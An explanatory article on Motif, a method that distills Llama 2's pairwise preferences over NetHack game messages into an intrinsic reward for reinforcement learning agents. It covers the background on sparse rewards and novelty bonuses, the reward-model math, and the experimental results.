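# Distilling language-model preferences over game events into intrinsic rewards in NetHack

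## NetHack and the reward problem before 2023

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) developed *Motif*, a method for training a game-playing program on the judgments of a language model. They gave Llama 2, a large language model from Meta, pairs of short messages from the computer game NetHack and asked which showed more progress. They trained a small neural network to turn those answers into numbers, and used the numbers to reward a separate program, the agent, which learned to play by trial and error. The agent never consulted the language model while it played. The method addresses an old difficulty in reinforcement learning, which is that somebody has to decide which events earn a reward. In NetHack, the obvious choices work badly.

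### The game

NetHack came out in 1987, and its developers still release new versions. The player steers one character, turn by turn, through a dungeon drawn on the screen as letters and punctuation marks. To win, the character must descend through more than fifty levels, take the Amulet of Yendor, and then escape through five final, very hard levels. The game generates most of each dungeon at random, so players can't reuse a memorised route in the next game. When the character dies, the player must start over with a new one. A pet, usually a kitten or a little dog, accompanies the character from the start and helps kill monsters.

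Much of NetHack's difficulty comes from how much a player has to know. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) count more than 450 items and 580 types of monster, and give the example of Medusa, who lives on an island deep in the dungeon. Her gaze kills at once, unless the character wears a towel over the eyes or holds up a mirror. The water around her rusts armour and wipes scrolls blank. A can of grease prevents this, but a cursed can gets grease on the character's hands, and the weapon slips out of them. Few people would work this out by playing, so they read a large wiki and guides written by other players, and it can still take them years to win once. A winning game may last hundreds of thousands of turns. According to *Dungeons and Data* (2022), an episode of NetHack (one game from start to finish) is ten to a hundred times as long as an episode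 of the strategy game StarCraft II.

When something happens, NetHack often prints a short message at the top of the screen, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues estimate that 10% to 20% of screens include one. Researchers also call these messages captions because they describe part of what the screen shows.

### The learning environment and its tasks

Küttler and colleagues turned the game into a research tool, the NetHack Learning Environment (NLE), without changing its rules. At each step the agent observes a 21-by-79 grid of symbols, the character's statistics, the inventory and the current message. It then chooses one of 93 actions, such as moving, kicking, eating or praying. On a laptop, NLE ran about 14,400 steps a second, compared with about 60 for a comparable Minecraft environment. This speed matters because agents of this kind need a billion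 steps or more.

Agents were far from being able to win the whole game, so the NLE included smaller tasks. Klissarov and colleagues used the five below, with smaller rewards than the original ones.

| Task | What pays | Reward in Küttler and colleagues | Reward in Klissarov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| score | any increase in the game score | the increase | the increase |
| staircase | getting down to level 2 (originally, reaching the stairs) | 100 | 50 |
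| staircase (level 3) | entering level 3 | not among the tasks | 50 |
| staircase (level 4) | entering level 4 | not among the tasks | 50 |
| oracle | standing next to the Oracle | 1,000 | 50 |

The Oracle is a character who appears in every game, somewhere between levels five and nine. To find her, an agent must take several staircases down and often search whole levels, with no reward on the way.

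All of these are extrinsic rewards, meaning they come from the task. An intrinsic reward comes from outside the task, and a researcher can add it to the task's reward or use it alone.

### Why the task's own reward is not enough

A reinforcement learning agent has a policy, here a neural network that chooses an action based on what the agent has observed. Training tries to raise the expected return. The return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for a little less because $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Klissarov and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which lets the agent play for a while and then makes actions more likely if the return after them was higher than predicted. PPO also limits how much one update can change the policy. The problem of working out which of several thousand earlier actions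 led to a reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the delay grows.

An agent that never receives a reward has no basis for preferring one action to another, so its policy cannot improve. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) write in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that reinforcement learning works when agents can easily find rewards by acting randomly, and tends to fail when they can't. Küttler and colleagues saw both cases in NetHack, where they trained agents for a billion steps with four different starting characters. On the staircase task, the agents succeeded in 50% to 80% of episodes, depending on the character, and learned to kick in locked doors. On the oracle task, they failed in all but one lucky episode, and the average agent barely left the first level.

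The game score avoids this problem because it rewards the agent often. It rises when the agent kills monsters, descends levels, collects gold and learns about items. Küttler and colleagues recommended it as the best available measure, but doubted that an agent could learn to win by maximising it. Expert players can win while deliberately keeping the score low. The tables in the same paper show that score and progress are only loosely related even among weak agents. Monk characters trained on the score averaged 748 points and reached dungeon level 5.4, while Monks trained only to uncover new parts of the map averaged 372 points and reached level 5.3. The second group did this by avoiding fights, a known human strategy, since the game sends stronger monsters against more experienced characters.

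The score also rewards actions most players would not take. Killing one's own pet earns points, and a dead pet can no longer take kills from the agent. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time.

*MiniHack the Planet* (2021) described the full game of NetHack as "beyond the capabilities of modern RL approaches". *BALROG* (2024) still listed sparse reward and credit assignment among the reasons why agents trained from scratch struggle with the game.

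### Rewarding novelty

The standard remedy for sparse rewards was to reward the agent for seeing new things. At each step the agent receives $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the extrinsic reward and $i_t$ is a novelty bonus. In a small environment, the bonus can shrink with the number of visits $n$ to a state, for instance as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Counting visits doesn't work in large environments because almost every state is new.

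Burda and colleagues' random network distillation (RND) replaces the count with a prediction error. A neural network with fixed random weights, the target, turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, trains on the agent's own observations to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the squared error $\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2$, which is small for observations like those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

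The random target is meant to avoid a problem with earlier methods, which trained a network to predict what would happen next and rewarded the agent for the network's errors. Such an agent can get stuck in front of anything random, like a television showing static, because the errors never stop. The target's output depends only on the current observation, so there is always a right answer to learn.

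RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, against 2,497 for PPO alone and 4,753 for an average human. But its agents rarely saved keys for later. The first level has six doors and four keys, each usable once, and an agent must leave easier doors shut to have keys for the last two. Burda and colleagues concluded that the method could not handle plans of this length.

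Novelty bonuses suit NetHack less well than Montezuma's Revenge. Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every game, so eventually only the areas at the edge of what the agent has explored are still novel. NetHack generates a new map for every game, and Küttler and colleagues argued that an agent that constantly encounters novel states learns little from being rewarded for novelty. Their experiments mostly support this. With the RND bonus alone, agents made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when the map stayed the same from game to game. When added to the task reward, the bonus helped three characters on the staircase task (the monk went from 77% to 91%) but hurt the wizard, who fell from 80% to 67%. It did not help on the oracle task.

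The two papers disagree, at least in tone, about how much RND helps on the score task. Küttler and colleagues report "substantial gains", whereas Klissarov and colleagues describe the benefits as minimal. The monk's average score rose from 748 to 780, and the valkyrie's and wizard's rose by about an eighth. Only the tourist, a very weak character, improved a lot, from 11 to 219. "Minimal" seems more accurate for any character that could already play a little.

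Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) object more generally in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that most novelty is useless. An agent rewarded for novelty could keep rearranging the furniture in a house forever. People do not explore like that, because they already know that keys open doors and snakes may be enemies.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Another line of work took the reward from people's judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned from these answers to score each moment of a clip. It used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the clip with the higher total score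 is more likely to be preferred. The agent trained on these scores with ordinary reinforcement learning, and people then compared new clips of its play. The researchers asked for comparisons because they found that people compared clips much more consistently than they gave absolute scores.

Training on surprisingly few comparisons, about 700, nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, although nobody had a reward function for backflips. Training on Atari games used 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results.

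Two of the findings bear directly on Motif. The first is that agents trained on a learned reward sometimes did better than agents trained on the real one. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the game's score gave it little to learn from. The human judges preferred any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences did better. The second finding is a warning for Motif, which collects its comparisons in advance. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning, the reward model had no training data from the situations that the agent reached later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on endlessly.

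Human judging is practical at this scale but not at a much larger one. The judges took three to five seconds per comparison, so Motif's half a million pairs would have taken them between about 400 and 700 hours. Chatbot developers had faced the same problem, and by 2022 some of them, notably Anthropic with its Constitutional AI method, were letting a language model do part of the judging. A language model had a further advantage for NetHack, because its training text from the internet probably included a good deal of what players wrote about the game.

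### Two earlier rewards from language models

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 grade a finished episode. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective (as a phrase or a few examples), the outcome of the episode in words, and a question asking whether the outcome met the objective. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

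One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. The agent had to learn to reject offers that a particular user would find unfair, such as those below 30%. Given ten labelled examples, GPT-3 did about as well as a conventional classifier trained on the same examples. With one example and a short explanation, only GPT-3 stayed accurate. Without the explanation, its labelling accuracy fell by about 32% on average.

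Having a language model give one verdict at the end suits short interactions such as the Ultimatum Game, which lasts a single step. Klissarov and colleagues object that a long game will not fit in the model's context window. Even with a longer context window, one verdict at the end of a game of many thousands of steps would be a sparse reward.

Du and colleagues came closer to what NetHack needs. In their method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), the language model receives a description of the agent's current situation and suggests things to do, such as chopping down a tree. After each action, a captioning program describes what the agent has just done. A text encoder $E$ turns the caption $c$ and each suggested goal $g_i$ into vectors, and the reward is the best match between them,

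$$\max_i \frac{E(c)\cdot E(g_i)}{\|E(c)\|\,\|E(g_i)\|},$$

provided it exceeds a threshold; otherwise the agent gets nothing. Goals that the agent has already achieved in the episode drop out, which stops it from collecting the same reward over and over.

The method was tested in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and in a simulator of household tidying. In Crafter, about 65% of the suggestions were sensible, suited the situation and were possible in the game. Another 14% ignored the situation, 16% defied common sense, and most of the rest were reasonable but not possible in the game, like building a house. Agents trained this way covered more of the useful behaviours than agents trained on novelty, and usually did as well or better on later tasks.

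Klissarov and colleagues class ELLM among methods "limited to task specification" that cannot use a model's common sense for exploration. That is hard to reconcile with the ELLM paper, which is about exploration. Their other contrasts are more convincing. ELLM needs a text description of the agent's situation, and NetHack supplies only occasional messages about events. ELLM as described also queries the language model for new goals at every step, while the NetHack agents in *Motif* trained at about 20,000 frames a second, far too fast for a query per frame. And ELLM's similarity score measures whether the agent did what the model suggested, not whether one achievement is worth more than another. Motif's language model instead ranks events from games that other agents have already played, and all the ranking is done before the new agent takes a step.

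## September 2023: how Motif turns comparisons of messages into a reward

Klissarov and colleagues released Motif as a preprint in September 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. The method has three phases, run one after another. First, a language model, called the annotator, compares messages from recorded games. Next, a reward model trains on the annotator's answers. Finally, a new agent learns to play using the resulting reward.

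### Judging instead of playing

Motif is based on the observation that evaluating is often easier than generating. A language model playing NetHack would have to read a map made of punctuation marks and choose from dozens of actions, thousands of times in a row. But it needs only general knowledge to judge that opening a door is better than walking into a wall. Klissarov and colleagues tried having a language model choose the actions, and the agent made no progress, though they acknowledge that much more work on the prompts might have changed this.

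A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, can learn fine control from billions of steps, but at the start it has no information about whether doors are worth opening. Motif therefore uses the language model only to judge events and leaves all the acting to the agent. Klissarov and colleagues explain in a blog post that the language model only has to indicate whether an event is good or bad, so nobody has to translate the whole game into text.

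The annotator receives only two messages and an instruction. Its input doesn't include the map, the character's health, the inventory, the action that produced each message, or what happened earlier in the game. "You hit the gnome lord!" is therefore the same input whether the character is healthy or about to die.

Hiding the map and the character's health from the annotator does limited harm, because the agent still sees both. If the reward model gives a high reward for hitting a gnome lord, an agent that fights at full health collects that reward and many later ones, while an agent that fights when nearly dead may collect it once and then die. Training maximises the sum of rewards over the episode, so the agent can learn from experience when a fight is worth having, and the annotator only has to be roughly right about which events are good in general.

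### Recording games to judge

The annotator needs messages to compare, so Klissarov and colleagues first recorded games played by an existing agent, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 (CDGPT5). It is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained with PPO, not a language model, despite its name. For each of ten random seeds, they trained it on the game score for a billion steps and recorded 100 games after every 100 million. This produced about 10,000 games and, by their count, about ten million observations.

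The recordings contain only observations, without actions or rewards. They are therefore easier to find than the data most other methods of learning from recordings need, and a video of somebody playing would do. The play doesn't have to be good, but it has to cover a reasonable variety of events. Recording at every stage of training helps, because an agent mostly produces messages about walls at first and more about monsters and stairs as it gains experience.

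Coverage matters because the reward model never trains on anything the new agent does. Motif therefore runs the same risk Christiano and colleagues encountered in Pong. If the new agent gets further than CDGPT5 did, it will produce messages the annotator never labeled, and the reward model can only estimate their value from their similarity to labeled messages.

The annotator never receives the game score, but the agent that produced the messages learned to play by pursuing it. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, object that this requires a reward from which an agent can already learn, which sparse-reward tasks lack. Their own system collects its messages during play instead.

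Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 random pairs of observations from the recordings. They used the same pairs in every experiment and changed only the annotations, so that any difference between two reward models came from the annotator or its instructions.

Motif's sample of pairs must have favoured screens with a message. Only 10% to 20% of NetHack screens show one, so if the pairs had come evenly from all screens, both messages would have been empty in at least 64% of them ($0.8^2$). In the dataset, the two messages were identical in only 5% to 10% of pairs, often because both were empty. Anybody who rebuilds the dataset without this preference would get mostly pairs of empty messages.

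### Asking Llama 2

The annotator was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the largest of the three sizes that Klissarov and colleagues used. They didn't train it further on NetHack, but they tested it with questions about the game and the player's goal. Its answers correctly described the random dungeon, the Amulet of Yendor and permanent death. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model from Google, described NetHack as a first-person shooter, so it would have been unsuitable as an annotator.

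A general instruction cast Llama 2 as a helpful and honest judge of good play. Klissarov and colleagues found that this wording kept it to the messages in front of it, whereas some other prompts led it to invent events that the messages did not mention. The instruction for each pair then set out a sequence of steps:

1. Describe what you know about NetHack, including its goal.
2. Analyse what each of the two messages means, using only the message and that knowledge.
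3. Compare the two.
4. Declare which is more likely to mean progress towards the goal, or answer "None".

The default prompt also had a sentence after the first step that gave killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs as examples of ways to raise the score. Other versions changed or removed this sentence.

Making the model write out its reasoning before the verdict is called chain-of-thought prompting. It often improves answers because the verdict can draw on that reasoning. The researchers also set the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to a low 0.1. Llama 2 would therefore have given nearly the same answer if asked about the same pair again.

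Klissarov and colleagues print Llama 2's full answer for two pairs of messages. In one pair, the first message was "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and the second was "It's solid stone.", which appears when the character walks into rock. Llama 2 chose the first. Its answer began with the goal of the game, then described the staircase as a sign that the character could go deeper into the dungeon and added that the helm might help in combat. It identified no similar benefit in the second message.

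Klissarov and colleagues present this as an example of the model's common sense and its ability to look ahead. The helm alone is enough to justify the model's choice, but part of its reasoning is wrong. The message describes a staircase *up*, which leads back towards the surface rather than deeper into the dungeon.

The other pair was an empty message and "It's solid stone." Llama 2 chose neither, which is again reasonable, although it took the second message to mean that the character was standing on a stone floor. Its answer ended with a remark that the character's surroundings, inventory and dungeon level would help in judging progress, but the annotator never receives this information.

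The two examples suggest that the verdicts were more reliable than the explanations, though they can't show how often such slips happened. The method keeps only the verdicts, which a short search pattern extracts by looking for 1, 2 or "none" in the expected format. If the pattern found nothing, the researchers continued the conversation by asking the model to state which description was best, and if that failed too, they dropped the pair. For most prompts they got an answer about 90% of the time, so they lost around 50,000 of the 500,000 pairs. They automatically labelled pairs of identical messages "none" without asking the model.

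If Llama 2 tended to favour whichever message came first, this would have had little lasting effect, because random sampling put each message first about half the time. Klissarov and colleagues noticed a tendency to prefer longer messages, which does not cancel out. A message's length is the same in every comparison, so long messages end up with scores that are too high.

The annotation took little time compared with human judging. Klissarov and colleagues estimate on their code page that the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 72 GPU hours to annotate 100,000 pairs on Nvidia V100s, a type of graphics processor that was already several years old. At that rate, 500,000 pairs take 360 GPU hours, or about two days on a machine with eight GPUs. They add that 100,000 pairs should be enough to roughly reproduce most of the results.

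At the same rate, judging every message during play with the language model would have taken a single GPU about 16 years, even if only a tenth of an agent's two billion training steps produced a message. Storing the judgments and reusing them for repeated messages would greatly reduce that time, but a trained reward model can also score messages the language model has never judged.

### Turning answers into numbers

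The reward model is a function $r_\phi$ that takes a message and returns a number, where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable weights of the network. Nobody tells it what the number for any particular message should be. Training only requires that the numbers predict the annotator's answers, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model. For two messages $a$ and $b$, the probability that the annotator prefers $a$ is

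$$P_\phi[a \succ b] = \frac{e^{r_\phi(a)}}{e^{r_\phi(a)} + e^{r_\phi(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\phi(a)-r_\phi(b))}}.$$

The second form shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the two numbers. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the annotator's actual answers as probable as possible. If $y$ is the answer for a pair (1, 2 or $\varnothing$ for "none"), the loss to minimise is

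$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[y=1]\log P_\phi[a \succ b] + \mathbb{1}[y=2]\log P_\phi[b \succ a] + \mathbb{1}[y=\varnothing]\log\sqrt{P_\phi[a \succ b]\,P_\phi[b \succ a]}\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all annotated pairs, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so exactly one of the three terms counts for each pair.

Taking a square root halves the logarithm, so the last term equals $\tfrac12\log P_\phi[a \succ b] + \tfrac12\log P_\phi[b \succ a]$. The loss therefore counts the annotator's "none" as half a vote for each message, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a target of one half for each.

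An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that, at some point in training, the reward model gives message $a$ a value of 1.2 and message $b$ a value of −0.8. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers $a$ is 0.88. What happens next depends on the answer:

| Annotator's answer | Loss | Effect on the gap | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| first message ($a$) | $-\ln 0.88 = 0.13$ | widens it a little | 0.12 |
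| second message ($b$) | $-\ln 0.12 = 2.13$ | narrows it sharply | 0.88 |
| none | $\tfrac12(0.13+2.13) = 1.13$ | narrows it | 0.38 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss changes with the gap. An answer hardly changes the two values if the model already gave it a high probability, but changes them a lot if the model gave it a low one. A "none" moves the two values towards each other until they are equal, where both probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the lowest possible for a "none" pair.

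"None" therefore counts as a judgment that two messages are about equally good, not as a missing answer. Klissarov and colleagues allow it because forced guesses would add noise when the model is uncertain, and because the option helps keep the rewards on a sensible scale.

The annotator never indicates how much better one message is than another, but the reward model still learns graded values because each message is compared with many others. If killing a newt usually beats walking into a wall but usually loses to finding a staircase, the only way to predict these answers with one number per message is to score killing a newt between the other two. Using one number per message also smooths out contradictions. If the annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, no set of numbers can satisfy all three answers, so training finds the values that best fit the whole dataset.

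If $a$ won every comparison with $b$, a larger gap would always fit the answers slightly better, so the gap could in principle grow without limit. The "none" answers, the contradictions and stopping the training early all keep the gaps smaller. The size of a gap therefore reflects how consistently one kind of message wins, and only loosely how much better it is.

Motif asks the language model to compare messages, although asking for a score from 1 to 10 would have been simpler. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey whose lead authors include Motif's first author, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model's direct verdicts may reliably detect success but are often too coarse to rank a situation among all the alternatives. Comparisons give a finer scale because each answer places a message relative to another. Christiano and colleagues similarly found that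 human judges were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. But Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues also note that simpler ways of using a language model's answers have since done surprisingly well in NetHack.

### A network that reads letters

For the reward model, Klissarov and colleagues reused a text-reading component from earlier work on exploration, a one-dimensional convolutional network that reads text character by character. The network converts each letter, digit or punctuation mark into a short list of numbers, then slides filters along the message that respond to particular short strings. Further layers combine these responses into a single value. The agent also observes the map and its game character's statistics, but the reward model receives only the message, as the annotator does.

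A network of this kind has no knowledge of English beyond what it learns from the annotated pairs. It can still give a sensible value to a message it has never seen if the spelling is familiar. If "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" were both preferred in their comparisons, the network learns to associate the string "You kill the" with a high value, and it will probably value a message about killing a new monster highly too. But it can't infer that an unfamiliar phrase describes something good, as Llama 2 might have done. The small network learns only Llama 2's preferences among the recorded messages and the spelling patterns those preferences share.

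Klissarov and colleagues trained the reward model on 80% of the annotated pairs and held out the other 20% to check its predictions. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 1,024 pairs, and stopped after ten passes through the data, when the loss on the held-out pairs had levelled off. They kept the reward model fixed from then on.

### Turning numbers into rewards

The numbers are not yet fit to use as rewards. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the differences between values, so adding 5 to every message's value would leave its predictions unchanged. Training therefore does not determine where zero lies, but the choice of zero greatly affects the agent. If every message's reward were 5 higher, the agent could collect a high total reward by producing any messages at all, such as the ones about walking into rock.

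Klissarov and colleagues deal with this in three steps. The first is normalisation: they subtract the mean $\mu$ of the reward model's values and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Zheng and colleagues, who write this step out as a formula, take both figures over the annotated dataset:

$$\tilde r(m) = \frac{r_\phi(m)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

An average message now has the value 0, and a message one standard deviation better than average has the value 1. The other two steps, a threshold and a count, give the intrinsic reward:

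$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[\tilde r(m) \ge \epsilon]\cdot\frac{\tilde r(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 3.$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median of the values, so any message in the lower half gives no reward. The episodic count $N(m)$ is the number of times that exact message has appeared in the current game, including the present occurrence.

To continue the invented example, suppose the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 1 and the median after normalisation is 0. Message $a$, with a value of 1.2, then has a normalised value of 1 and gives a reward of 1 the first time it appears. Message $b$, with a value of −0.8, has a normalised value of −1, which is below the threshold, so it gives no reward.

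### Why the lower half pays nothing

The threshold is meant to reduce noise. The annotator makes mistakes, and many NetHack messages are neither good nor bad. Without a threshold, small errors in the values of these common messages would give the agent tiny rewards and penalties at every turn.

But the threshold also removes information. The messages with the lowest values included two about kicking a pet (a kitten and a little dog), and the annotator was surely right about those. With the threshold, kicking a pet earns zero reward, the same as walking into a wall. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that they sacrifice some of the reward's meaning to reduce noise. An agent trained on this reward alone is never punished for bad behaviour, so it has a reason to avoid such behaviour only when it interferes with earning reward.

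A small exception arises because the threshold is at the median, while zero is at the mean. If a few messages have very high values, the mean lies above the median, and messages between the two pass the threshold with a slightly negative reward. No other message can lower the agent's total, so apart from these cases, living longer can only add to it. The agent therefore has a reason to stay alive, even though no message gives a reward for survival itself.

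### Why the count stops loops

Without the count, the agent could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly opening and closing a single door. "The door opens." was among the messages with the highest values, and the agent would collect the full reward each time the door opened. An agent that maximises its return would therefore have no reason to leave.

Dividing by the cube of the count puts a ceiling on this. The second occurrence pays $1/8$ of the first, the third pays $1/27$, and so on. Even if the message appears for ever, the total comes to only

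$$1+\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{27}+\frac{1}{64}+\dots \approx 1.202$$

times the first reward. The exponent has to be larger than 1 for such a ceiling to exist. The table compares the total payment from one message, in multiples of its first reward, under three exponents.

| Times the message has appeared | No count ($\beta = 0$) | Plain count ($\beta = 1$) | Motif ($\beta = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
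| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.198 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.202 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.202 |

With Motif's setting, all the repeats of a message together are worth a fifth of the first occurrence. Once the agent has opened a door, it therefore earns more by finding one new message of equal value than by opening and closing that door for the rest of the game. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count, their agents fell into endless loops, trying to interact with armour and weapons that their set of actions did not let them use.

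Although this resembles a novelty bonus, which rewards anything new, Motif uses the count only to reduce the reward for repeated messages. The annotator's preferences determine which messages earn a reward, so a new message in the lower half of the ranking still earns nothing. ELLM's rule against repeats was stricter, since it rewarded each goal only once per episode.

The count applies to the exact text of a message. Killing a newt and killing a gecko produce different messages, so each earns its full reward the first time, while killing a tenth newt earns a thousandth of the reward for the first. Picking up two gold pieces and picking up three also count as different events, because the number is part of the message. "You descend the stairs.", another of the highly valued messages, is the same on every level. The second descent in a game therefore earns an eighth of the reward for the first,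 and the third earns a twenty-seventh, even though reaching level 4 is a greater achievement than reaching level 2. On a new level, the agent is rewarded mostly for new things that happen there.

### Training the agent

The agent receives a weighted sum of the two rewards,

$$r_{\text{effective}} = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2\, r,$$

where $r$ is the extrinsic reward from the task. The weight $\alpha_1$ of the intrinsic reward was always 0.1. The weight $\alpha_2$ was 0.1 for the score task and 10 for the tasks with sparse rewards.

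These weights balance the game's reward and the intrinsic reward very differently across tasks. On the score task, one point of game score counts as much as a message with a normalised value of 1. On the oracle task, the same message adds only 0.1, while standing next to the Oracle earns a reward of 50, which the weight raises to 500. The intrinsic reward is meant to guide the agent until it finds the goal. Once the agent has reached the goal a few times, by whatever route, the goal's reward outweighs everything else.

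The new agent had the same design as CDGPT5, the agent that had recorded the games, but it was trained from scratch. It processed the message, the character's statistics and the map around the character separately, then combined the results to choose an action. Klissarov and colleagues ran 480 games in parallel and trained the agent for two billion steps, which takes a little over a day at 20,000 steps a second. Computing the reward for a message takes only one pass through a small network.

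They made one change to the game's controls, altering an action so that it makes the character eat a random item from the inventory. NLE has an action for eating, but a known flaw prevented the agent from using it on most of the food it carried.

In some experiments they set $\alpha_2$ to zero, so that the agent learned from the messages alone. For the tasks of reaching level 3 or level 4, they also changed when an episode ends. Normally the game stops as soon as the agent reaches the goal. Stopping there would in effect have punished an agent that receives no reward for the goal, because it would lose all the rewards from later messages, so in these runs the game continued until the character died.

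## What Motif achieved against the game-score reward and other baselines

Klissarov and colleagues compared agents that shared the CDGPT5 design but were trained on different rewards: the task's own reward, the task's reward plus the RND novelty bonus, Motif's intrinsic reward alone, or Motif's reward plus the task's. They trained each kind of agent ten times from different random seeds, because runs with the same settings can produce very different results, and reported the average and standard deviation. The added action that eats a random item was part of the environment, so the baseline agents should have had it too. The agents of Küttler and colleagues lacked this action, so their scores are not directly comparable with these.

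### The game score

The agent trained on Motif's reward alone got a higher game score than the agent trained on the score. The agent trained on both rewards did better still and learned faster. Klissarov and colleagues kept these claims word for word in the abstract of the 2024 conference version.

The Motif researchers believe this was the first time that deep reinforcement learning on an intrinsic reward alone beat training on the real reward in a complex game where that reward comes fairly often. A learned reward also beat the game score in Enduro, but Enduro rarely awards points, whereas NetHack awards them for almost every kill.

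The paper plots the scores as curves and has no table of final values. Klissarov and colleagues released the average returns for each task, over several seeds, in a data file with their code. In the paper, they describe the gain only roughly, writing that Motif sometimes doubled the performance of the agents that had recorded the games. Those agents had trained for one billion steps and the Motif agents trained for two billion, so longer training may explain some of the doubling.

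Other work suggests what that means in points. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), a report on a competition between NetHack-playing programs, gives CDGPT5 a mean score of about 700 after less than a day of training, compared with about 400 for the older standard agent. In *Syllabus* (2024), agents of the same design, trained with different software, averaged close to 1,000 but no higher. Doubling the two CDGPT5 averages gives roughly 1,400 to 2,000 points.

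That is still a beginner's score, since the players' wiki, as cited in *LuckyMera* (2023), puts beginners below 2,000. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus note in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) that hand-written bots in the 2021 competition had a median score more than four times that of the neural agents. Their own best neural agent, which learned partly by imitating such a bot, averaged 1,551. These numbers give a sense of scale but can't be used to rank the agents, because they come from different set-ups and the competition included characters that CDGPT5 plays badly, such as the tourist.

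### Getting down the stairs

On the easiest staircase task, which ends at level 2, Motif learned faster than the baselines, but RND ended with a higher success rate. Klissarov and colleagues do not explain why. RND rewards novelty, which is a good guide when the goal is one staircase away. Part of Motif's reward comes from fights on the first level, and an agent that fights may die before it finds the stairs, which could explain the difference.

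On the other two tasks, by contrast, agents with only the task's reward never reached level 3 or level 4, and neither did agents with RND. Agents with only Motif's reward made significant progress on both tasks, and adding the task's reward helped further.

Zheng and colleagues later reran Motif from the released code, with five seeds and a newer annotator, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Agents trained on the task's reward alone again failed completely on these tasks, while Motif did well. Two of the team had also worked on Motif, so the rerun was not fully independent.

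The zeros make levels 3 and 4 look harder to reach than they are. The Monks that Küttler and colleagues trained on the game score got past both levels on average. An agent fails the level 4 task because it gets no reward for reaching levels 2 and 3, so it never learns to look for stairs. A fairer baseline would have received the game score as its intrinsic reward, plus the 50 points for the goal, but the paper doesn't include one. The staircase results therefore show that Motif can supply a frequent reward where a task has none, but not that its reward is better than the game score for getting downstairs.

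### Rewarding novelty, or rewarding every message

A weak choice of baseline could have flattered Motif, so Klissarov and colleagues added two newer novelty methods. NovelD uses an RND-style novelty measure $n(s)$ but rewards the increase from one state to the next,

$$\max\big(n(s_{t+1})-\alpha\, n(s_t),\,0\big),$$

and only on the first visit to a state in an episode. The agent is paid for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, and not for staying there. E3B describes each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and pays

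$$\phi(s)^\top C^{-1}\phi(s),$$

where the matrix $C$ accumulates the features of all the states so far in the episode. The bonus is large when a state differs from everything earlier in the same game. The features come from a network that learns to guess which action led from one observation to the next, so they tend to leave out things the agent cannot influence.

Klissarov and colleagues tuned both methods, trying six weights for each bonus, from 0.0001 to 10, and two values of one further setting. They also tried six weights for RND. None of the novelty methods significantly improved on training with the score alone on the score task, and none made meaningful progress on the oracle task.

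The paper is inconsistent about the level 4 task. An appendix reports that some of the additional baselines, which it doesn't name, made gains on this task when they also received its reward. But a caption in the main paper states that NovelD and E3B brought no benefit over RND, which never succeeded at it. Either the caption is too strong, or the gains came from the one remaining baseline, which is the most informative of them.

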